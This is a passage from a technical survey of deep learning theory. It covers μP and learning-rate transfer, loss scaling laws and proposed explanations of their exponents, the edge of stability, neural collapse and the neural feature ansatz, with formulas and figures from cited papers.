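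They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ · Nᶜ for the learning rate, and asked which exponents keep training stable without bringing it to a halt. According to Simon and colleagues, every choice that meets this condition leads either to frozen features, as with the tangent kernel, or to features that evolve. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the choice that lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable.

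In a hidden layer, a neuron's input is a sum Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ over N activations. As in the recursions for random networks, independent initial weights of size 1/√N keep this sum at order one, since its terms partly cancel. Training updates add up instead, because the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is proportional to hⱼ. The Adam optimiser changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient, so the neuron's input changes by about Nη. The learning rate must therefore fall as 1/N to keep this change from growing with width. An engineer who finds the best value at width 256 should divide it by 16 at width 4,096. μP also shrinks the output layer, much like the division by N in the mean-field limit.

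Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the consequence in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by training transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Under the standard parameterisation, with one learning rate for all layers and no adjustment for width, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant. An engineer could therefore tune the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training) on a small model and reuse them in a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Yang and colleagues validated the method on transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) went up to 10 billion, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

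### Why transfer works at realistic widths

Tensor Programs theory suggests that the best learning rate settles down as the width goes to infinity, but not how soon. Even the convergence had no proof for multilayer networks until Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, supplied one for deep linear networks, which have no φ. After one step of gradient descent, the output of such a network is a polynomial in η. The coefficient of ηᵏ shrinks as N^(−(k−1)/2), so in a wide network only the linear term matters and the loss is a parabola in η. For a single training input x with d entries, the best learning rate tends to

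η = d / (L|x|²),

where L is the number of trained layers. The width has dropped out, and so has the target y: the best first step is the same whatever the network has to learn about x. At finite width the best value is off by about 1/√N. Hayou also proves convergence for later steps, and shows that under the standard parameterisation the best learning rate falls to zero.

Hyperparameter transfer is worthwhile only if the best hyperparameters converge fast enough as width grows. Near a smooth minimum, a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss by about b². Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare this increase with a, the gap between the best loss at a given width and the best loss at infinite width. They prove that tuning a small model and transferring the result beats tuning the large model directly with the same compute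 exactly when b² shrinks faster than a.

μP does not guarantee this. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network to decide whether a random 64-dimensional vector was longer than the median length, the best learning rate kept drifting with width, and b² shrank no faster than a. A small language model behaved much better. The learning rate that was best at width 128 was still essentially optimal at 2,048, even though the loss itself was improving only slowly, with the gap closing roughly as 1/√N.

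Ghosh and colleagues suggest an explanation. They split every update into components and ranked them by how much they changed the loss. In the language model, the top 60 components in each layer accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The remaining components improved as the model got wider but hardly affected which learning rate was best. When they trained the same model with Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over many directions, the pattern was weaker and transfer was less reliable. This evidence is qualitative, since nobody can train the infinitely wide model for comparison. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the stable components matched the easy images and the width-sensitive components matched the hard ones.

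Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, dispute that μP's reasoning explains its success. The 1/N rule assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs, but in their language models this was true only briefly at the start of training, because the batches were so large. Each token's contribution to the gradient lines up with its own activations, but the other tokens' contributions interfere, and this interference dominates when the batch is much larger than the width. Their batches had 1,048,576 tokens and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, whereas the infinite-width limit assumes that the width is much larger than the batch.

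Kosson and colleagues found that later in training, learning-rate transfer depended mostly on weight decay. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The weights eventually reach a steady size at which each update, as a fraction of the weights, is proportional to √(ηλ). Under μP a wider model has a smaller η, so if λ stays fixed its relative updates are also smaller, and in runs of 20 billion tokens the learning rate transferred poorly. If engineers raise λ by the same factor that μP lowers η, relative updates eventually become equal at all widths, and the learning rate transfers well. This cancels μP's adjustment for most of the run and leaves only a gentler start, similar to a warm-up, in which engineers gradually raise the learning rate. They could sometimes get the same benefit without μP by using a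 longer, exponential warm-up, though it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

So the rule works in practice partly for reasons missing from its derivation. Hayou's proof doesn't fully explain why it works, because the proof covers only linear networks trained on a fixed dataset with plain gradient descent.

### Depth and mixtures of experts

The original rule covers only width. In a transformer with L layers, one can scale the update of each layer as

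h ← h + L^(−α) F(h).

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared α = 1/2 with α = 1. The argument is the same as for the sum over neurons, with layers in place of neurons. At α = 1/2, the final vector changes by order one even if each layer's function F changes by only 1/√L, so every layer is nearly linear in its own weights. The model as a whole can then pass the test for feature learning while its individual layers stay lazy. At α = 1, each F has to change by order one to produce the same change in the final vector.

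In experiments with 2 to 128 layers, only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable. Dey and colleagues call this version CompleteP. At 1.9 billion parameters, it used 11.8% less computation than μP when each method used its best shape, and 34.4% less when the models had 179 layers.

Hyperparameter transfer is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to select a few of them for each token. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still called extending μP to these models an open challenge. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, then obtained reliable transfer from 51 million to 2 billion parameters, varying the width, depth, number of experts and expert size one at a time while keeping the share of active experts fixed.

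Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, increased several of these dimensions together. They derived the one scaling that meets all of μP's formal criteria, but when the number of experts grew with the width, the best learning rate could still shift and larger models could train worse than smaller ones. This happens because experts start with independent random weights, so their responses to a change in an earlier layer largely cancel when the model averages them, and the cancellation is more complete with more experts. For models with many small experts, the remedy is to increase the initial variance of the experts' output weights in proportion to the number of experts. With this and related corrections, the best learning rate transferred again and larger models did better.

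### What "feature learning" leaves open

In this literature, a network learns features if its activations on a given input change by order one during training. This means that the typical size of the change in an activation lies between the same two positive constants at every large width. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the right definition, but say everyone agrees that activations must at least change.

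The condition that Δz is of order one sets the scale of the change in activations but not its direction. Suppose the inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. One network learns whether the first number is positive, and another learns whether the second is. Both start from the same distribution of random weights. Swapping the first two coordinates turns one problem into the other, so on average the two networks have the same loss curve, the same size of change in activations and the same best learning rate. μP prescribes the same settings for both. But the first network's neurons come to respond to the first number and the second network's to the second, a difference the condition does not capture.

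The full mean-field equations depend on the data. Solving them for a given task gives a distribution of weights that shows which directions the neurons have come to favour. Theorists have done this for some simplified problems, and the tasks they have studied include modular addition. For transformers trained on text, they mostly use the theory to work out how hyperparameters should scale, and they can find the exponents without solving the equations. Jiang and colleagues use a version that tracks, among other things, the inner products h(x) · h(x′) between the activations for different inputs. Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves these inner products unchanged, so even an exact prediction of them would not identify what any single neuron represents.

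### Use in large training runs

The use of μP in large models gives some support to its reputation as a practical success. Kosson and colleagues list several language models with published recipes that used some variant of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. For commercial models with unpublished recipes, they have only hints of its use. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

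*Quick Paper Review*, an essay about the paper by Simon and colleagues, argues that engineers could have found such scaling rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Its author also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that the academic theory has not been useful for large language models. The first point is largely right for width, since the counting argument for the 1/N rule needs only one linear layer. Katie Everett and colleagues also found in 2024 that standard initialisation with a separately scaled learning rate for each layer transfers at least as well as full μP. Toy models are less helpful when several dimensions grow at once. Jiang and colleagues argue that counting alone could not have justified their conclusion that settings transfer across expert sizes, and Vankadara and colleagues found the fault in μP by analysing the limit in detail.

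The strongest empirical challenge comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* Instead of a theoretical rule, they fitted a formula to experiments on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters:

η = 38.46 · P^(−0.222) · D^(−0.351),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with this formula and once with an extended version of μP. The fitted formula gave better models at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 42.2% with μP.

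Zhou and colleagues also looked for the instability that μP is supposed to prevent. They did not find it in their standard models, but it appeared when they removed a component that normalises the queries and keys in attention. Newer architectures apparently already provide some of the stability that μP was designed to provide. The study tested only mixture-of-experts models, so dense models may behave differently. Still, a team that can do a series of small training runs may now do at least as well by fitting a curve to the results as by using μP.

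### The Discretization Hypothesis

All of this work assumes that real networks resemble infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to numerical physics. To simulate heat flow through a metal bar, a programmer divides the bar into short segments, and using more segments brings the result closer to the exact solution. On this view, a practical network is a coarse, noisy approximation to an infinitely large one. Its finite size saves time, memory and data but generally worsens its performance.

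Simon and colleagues also say that the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else can provide. That would be hard to show. The mixture-of-experts models that got worse as they grew looked like a counterexample until Vankadara and colleagues changed the scaling and found a limit that the models approached, improving as they grew. Defenders of the hypothesis can respond to a failure by looking for a better limit, and because nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, it is unclear when they should stop looking.

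It also matters which quantities go to infinity together. Kosson's batch sizes were far larger than the widths of the layers, but a limit in which only the width grows makes the layers far wider than the batch size. An infinitely large model trained on a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly, so it cannot be used to study how the loss depends on model size. Simon and colleagues expect that theorists will need limits in which the model and the dataset grow together to study this dependence.

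## Scaling laws for the loss

Experimenters have measured many times what happens when a model and its dataset grow together, but theorists still can't fully explain it. Within one family of models, the loss falls along a smooth curve that a short formula fits well. These formulas, called scaling laws, are probably the most widely used coarse regularities in deep learning.

### The formula and its exponents

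The loss of a language model is usually its cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a held-out text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.30.

The most common scaling law is

L = E + A·N^(−ν) + B·D^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five letters to experiments. E is the irreducible loss. It remains however large the model and the dataset become, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from the limited model and the limited data.

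Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to runs DeepMind published in 2022. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, ν = 0.347 and α = 0.367. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which here is 6.6 times as much, or 132 billion tokens. Halving the parameter term takes 7.4 times as many parameters. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 49 times the computation. Smaller exponents require much larger increases. Halving the data term takes 12 times as much data at α = 0.28 and 1,024 times as much at α = 0.1.

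The fitted exponent also depends on whether the formula includes E, the irreducible term. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with and without this term. Leaving it out cut the exponent nearly in half.

### Where the laws stand in 2026

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws famous in 2020. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and dataset should each grow about 3.2-fold, and they trained a model called Chinchilla using this rule. By that standard, earlier language models were trained on far too little text.

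Much of the disagreement came from whether embedding parameters were counted. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both answers with two-layer transformers that read 100 tokens at a time. When they counted the embedding parameters, the best model size and dataset size grew at nearly the same rate. When they left them out, the best model size grew as the 0.74th power of computation, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The transformers' parameter exponent was about 0.35, the same as in the Chinchilla data, though their data exponent was higher, about 0.5. A two-layer network cannot carry out many of the multi-step computations that a deep one can, so nearly identical exponents are weak evidence that two models work alike.

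Scaling laws describe well-tuned models, so fitting them also depends on how thoroughly each model size is tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

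Researchers also question the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network and predicted the losses of held-out Chinchilla runs with about half the squared error. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the functional form may be an artefact of fits with too few free parameters.

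The classical formula also assumes that a model sees every token once, but developers are running short of new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the law by converting each reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh data. With this conversion, runs that reuse data fall on the classical curve.

### Power laws inherited from the data

Scaling laws are useful without an explanation, but theorists want to know why the curve is a power law and what sets its exponent. Simon and colleagues answer "We still do not know." Many of the proposals trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, and they share a simple sum. Suppose a task has many parts, the kth part contributes k^(−s) to the loss until the model learns it, and the model has learned the first n. The remaining loss is

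Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ k^(−s) ≈ n^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1),

which is a power law in n with exponent s − 1.

In kernel theories, the parts are patterns that a model with a fixed kernel learns separately. A network in the lazy limit is one such model. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast the model learns each pattern, and if they follow a power law, so does the loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) argues that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance because language models learn their own features during training.

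Another account, by Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan, relies on the dimension of the data. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional region and a model with N parameters divides it into about N patches, each patch has a side of about N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation to a smooth function within a patch is off by about the square of the side, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d), which is slower when d is larger. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious region of this kind.

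Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the sum to skills. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently used ones first. If skill k is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(ν+1)), and every skill lowers the loss equally where it is useful, then the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to n^(−ν). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is ν. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn then satisfies D·n^(−(ν+1)) = constant, so n grows as D^(1/(ν+1)) and

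α = ν/(ν + 1).

They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

Language fits this account less neatly. The loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, so if the account is right, most predictions must draw on several skills at once. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank along a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The expected slope came from a fit that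 left out the irreducible loss, and including it would move the expected slope to roughly −1.15, closer to the measurement.

The relation between the exponents is a harder problem for the theory. It predicts α = ν/(ν + 1), which is always smaller than ν, so the Chinchilla value of ν = 0.347 implies α = 0.26, well below the fitted 0.367. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

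Of these explanations, the skills model comes closest to describing what a network computes, because it treats each skill as a piece of computation. But its formula for the loss uses only the skills' frequencies. If the skills of adding two numbers and recalling a capital city swapped places in the frequency ranking, the formula would give the same loss curve. The curve also doesn't depend on how the network adds.

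### Power laws without power-law data

A language model whose vectors have a few thousand dimensions must represent 50,000 or more tokens. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, study how having more tokens than dimensions affects the loss. They use "feature" for an item that a network has to represent as a direction, and they treat tokens as the features in language models. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

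The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. If these overlaps cause most of the error, the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width m halves it. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for a wide range of feature frequencies in a small model that compressed its inputs and then reconstructed them. When they discouraged superposition, the model stored only the most frequent features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies also followed one.

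They then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. That is close to 1, but the fit doesn't establish the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the supporting measurements of overlap concern the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

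Barkeshli and colleagues built a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined at random by 50,000 edges and generated sequences by stepping from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the graph nor the sequences contained a power law. The losses of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

We should expect some power law, because even simple counting produces one. An estimate of a probability from D examples is off by about 1/√D, and the excess cross-entropy grows with the square of a small error, so the excess loss falls as 1/D. The structure of the data still affects the exponent. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for sequences that preserved only which word tends to follow which, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for both text from a two-layer transformer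 and real text. So the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, but this does not show which source of the power law matters most for language.

The softmax function provides yet another route. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analyse a one-layer model that learns to make nearly certain predictions. To become more certain, it has to increase the overall size b of its output scores. Once b is large, most of the remaining loss comes from inputs whose two highest scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs falls as 1/b. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/b and its gradient to 1/b². Gradient descent then gives

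db/dt ∝ 1/b², so b ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3),

where t is training time. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in small models in which the softmax inside an attention layer has to become sharply peaked.

When a model sees each token once, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so α should also be 1/3. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that this value lies between Hoffmann's original estimate of 0.28 and a replication's 0.37. Four Pythia models had time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. Liu and Gore propose that all current language models share the same exponents, and that the data and architectural details mainly change the coefficients; if so, the exponent contains almost no information about language.

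### Predicting the exponent from text

Most of these theories explain how an exponent could arise, or fit one after the fact. Cagnetta and colleagues instead calculate the data exponent for a particular collection of text from two of its statistical properties.

One is the conditional entropy Hₙ, the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that knows the previous n tokens. More context can only help, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the benefit follows a power law:

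Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other is the correlation between tokens n places apart. A matrix records, for each pair of tokens u and v, how often v appears n places after u minus how often it would by chance. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance, and it falls as n^(−β).

The prediction takes three steps:

1. With D training tokens, random sampling error in the matrix is about 1/√D. A correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the furthest useful distance is n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
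2. Suppose that the network makes nearly full use of the previous n* tokens and no use of anything earlier. Its loss is then about H at n*.
3. Substituting n* into the entropy law gives a reducible loss proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore

α = γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for TinyStories and for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also trained GPT-2-style transformers on different amounts of each dataset and fitted the scaling exponent directly.

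| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α, first eight points (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful distance takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the reducible loss by 20%. Halving the reducible loss would take 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on WikiText.

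The theory also passed a more detailed test, in which Cagnetta and colleagues measured a separate learning curve for predictions from each context length n. When they multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β), the curves nearly coincided. LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories also had a loss curve compatible with an exponent of 0.185, but their curves for individual context lengths lined up best at a β of about 0.65, which is outside the measured range. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this mismatch.

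The inputs are more uncertain than their small error bars indicate. There are too many possible contexts to measure Hₙ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent results, as did a method with no trained weights that looks up matching passages in the text. But the central WikiText value of γ comes from only three context lengths.

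The exponents measured by Cagnetta and colleagues also conflict with the one-third law. Liu and Gore argue that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe only early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also study models limited only by the size of the dataset, whereas the one-third law concerns progress over training time. Part of the gap may arise because they fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the losses without subtracting an irreducible term, which tends to lower the exponent. Still, their fitted exponents for the two collections differ, which is evidence that the exponent depends on the text at this scale.

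With the largest datasets in these experiments, the useful distance was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once, and nobody knows whether the same formula holds at that scale.

### The assumption of fast learning

Most of what a network does is contained in the second step of the derivation. Once a correlation at some distance is detectable, the network is supposed to learn quickly how to use all the tokens up to that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues also work out what happens if it does not. If the loss from imperfect use of those tokens falls as D^(−δ), the exponent becomes

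α = min(δ, γ/(2β)).

For a slow learner, δ is the smaller number, and the statistics of the text no longer determine the exponent.

The assumption of fast learning is hard to satisfy. The experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which allows about 10³⁹ different contexts of ten tokens. A program that kept a separate count for every context would almost never see the same one twice. To do well, a network has to find what different contexts have in common, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" and "the dogs in the garden" both take a plural verb. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of word counts to fail at this.

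They checked the assumption for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories by estimating δ at context lengths of up to 12 tokens. Every estimate was above 0.185, as the theory requires. The comparison somewhat favors the theory, because they subtracted an irreducible loss when estimating δ but not when estimating γ. It also covers only short contexts.

The formula is simple because it assumes that the structured computation succeeds. Hₙ is the uncertainty of a predictor that uses n tokens perfectly, regardless of how it does so. The theory can estimate how much text a network needs before the link between "keys" and a later "are" becomes detectable, but it does not describe how the network works out that "keys" is the subject. The detection threshold is also not a strict limit for every network, since convolutional networks learn from less data than the argument suggests on some artificial hierarchical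 data.

This result is also coarse. As with the scrambled photographs, replacing every token in TinyStories according to a fixed code leaves γ, β and the predicted exponent unchanged, but a network trained on the coded text computes a different function. Cagnetta and colleagues set aside a bump in the correlations at about ten tokens because they wanted a description "intentionally insensitive to such details". They also suggest that many deep architectures, possibly including convolutional networks, have the same exponent on the same text.

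### Equal loss and different behaviour

The loss is an average, so large differences in rare cases can barely change it. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model without it has a loss 5 higher on each of those tokens, its average loss is only 0.0005 higher.

In 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and measured test accuracy instead of loss. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They were also tested on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor," where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

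*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports related differences in larger language models, where open models with the same validation loss can score differently on downstream tasks. It criticises the usual average loss for giving every token equal importance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. Models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

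Extra computation does not always improve a particular ability either. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that pretrained models sometimes score lower than models trained with less computation, although the best scores developers reach after further training rise more steadily.

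There is good evidence on the other side. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between the loss on one dataset and the loss on other datasets and tasks depended mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, the tokenizer and even the choice between the Llama and Mamba architectures generally made little difference. Lourie and colleagues go further and treat models with the same pretraining data and the same loss as equally capable. That may often be a reasonable approximation for average scores on standard tasks, but it does not cover the altered sentences in McCoy's experiment or how much a model gains from later fine-tuning.

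The loss also doesn't determine the steps of the computation. Llama's attention heads can access each earlier token separately, whereas Mamba compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token. When a Llama model and a Mamba model reach the same loss and the same benchmark scores, they must use at least partly different steps.

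## Statistical regularities inside trained networks

Two models with the same loss can differ internally, so researchers have also looked for laws about weights and activations. They have found several that hold across architectures and tasks. Most of these laws give no information about the computation a network performs, but one identifies which parts of the input the network relies on.

### The edge of stability

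Suppose a network had a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, and x converges to the minimum at zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step takes x across the minimum and farther away from it. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, while 210 gives −1.1, which multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 6.7 in 20 steps.

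In a real network, the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights move. The sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. They found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. Classical theory suggests that training can work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η, but the loss kept falling over long periods, even though it went up and down over short ones. They named this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues show the pattern for three architectures on CIFAR-10, each at several learning rates.

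In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run. They trained an image transformer at η = 0.01, and its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the loss rose. Then the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again.

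A quadratic loss cannot explain the drop, because its curvature never changes. The explanation, which Alex Damian and colleagues had worked out earlier, needs one more term of the Taylor series. Let w̄ be the centre of the swing, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient is then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term produces the swing and averages to zero because the displacements to either side cancel. The last term contains x², so it does not cancel. On average, gradient descent therefore also moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and larger swings strengthen this effect.

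Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path that Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. With one unstable direction it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the mean square of the swings. They do not fit σ² to the data. Only one value exactly cancels the tendency of the sharpness to rise and so keeps it at 2/η. On this account, full-batch training follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. The learning rate sets both the speed of training and the highest sharpness it can sustain, so doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the ceiling from 200 to 100.

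Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on six architectures, using image classification and a sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. It was less accurate at high learning rates, in networks with ReLU, and often with a cross-entropy loss. The derivation is informal and does not cover momentum or the small random batches that engineers normally use. Theorists have since studied the edge of stability in both settings, in papers cited by *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in simplified cases such as deep linear networks.

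The threshold 2/η is the same for a network that classifies photographs and one that sorts numbers. The central flow is much more detailed and can follow every weight, but it gets all its information about the task from the loss function, which it treats as a black box. Computing the flow to the end produces a set of trained weights without explaining what they do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show how the curvature penalty affects what a network learns.

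### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described another regularity, which they called neural collapse, in the last hidden layer of classifiers. They reported that, late in training, the activations for all examples of a class gather tightly around their average. The class averages also form a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

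The angles follow from the symmetry. Measure the averages of the C classes from their common centre, so that they are vectors of equal length r that add up to zero, with the same angle θ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is

Cr² + C(C − 1)r² cos θ = 0,

which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

In a fully collapsed network trained on CIFAR-10, the average for cats is exactly as far from the average for dogs as from the average for trucks, so the arrangement doesn't reflect what the classes mean. Simon and colleagues credit Zhihui Zhu and colleagues with showing in 2021 that this arrangement, a simplex, minimises a cross-entropy loss with a small amount of weight decay. Roughly, spreading the classes evenly lets the last layer separate them with the smallest weights. This standard explanation doesn't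 depend on what the classes mean either, so it would apply equally to a network that had memorised random labels.

Neural collapse describes where the examples end up but not how the network sorted them. Researchers have also found that the classes separate gradually from layer to layer, often at a regular rate. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) proposes that the matrix named in its title drives this separation. The same matrix appears in a law about the first layer, which reveals more about what a network has learned.

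### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer. The neural feature ansatz is such a guess about the weights of a trained network. A "feature" here is a direction in the input, or weighted combination of input numbers, that the network responds to.

For a network with a single output f(x), the average gradient outer product is the matrix

G = average over inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

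where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input number. The ith diagonal entry of G is the average squared response to input i, and the other entries record which inputs act together. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, if the output never responds to some input, the corresponding entries of G are zero, and multiplying the data by G removes that input. The ansatz relates G to the first-layer weights W:

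WᵀW ∝ G^α,

for some power α, often ½. The ith diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights leaving input i. The ansatz thus implies that the first layer gives large weights to the inputs that matter for the output.

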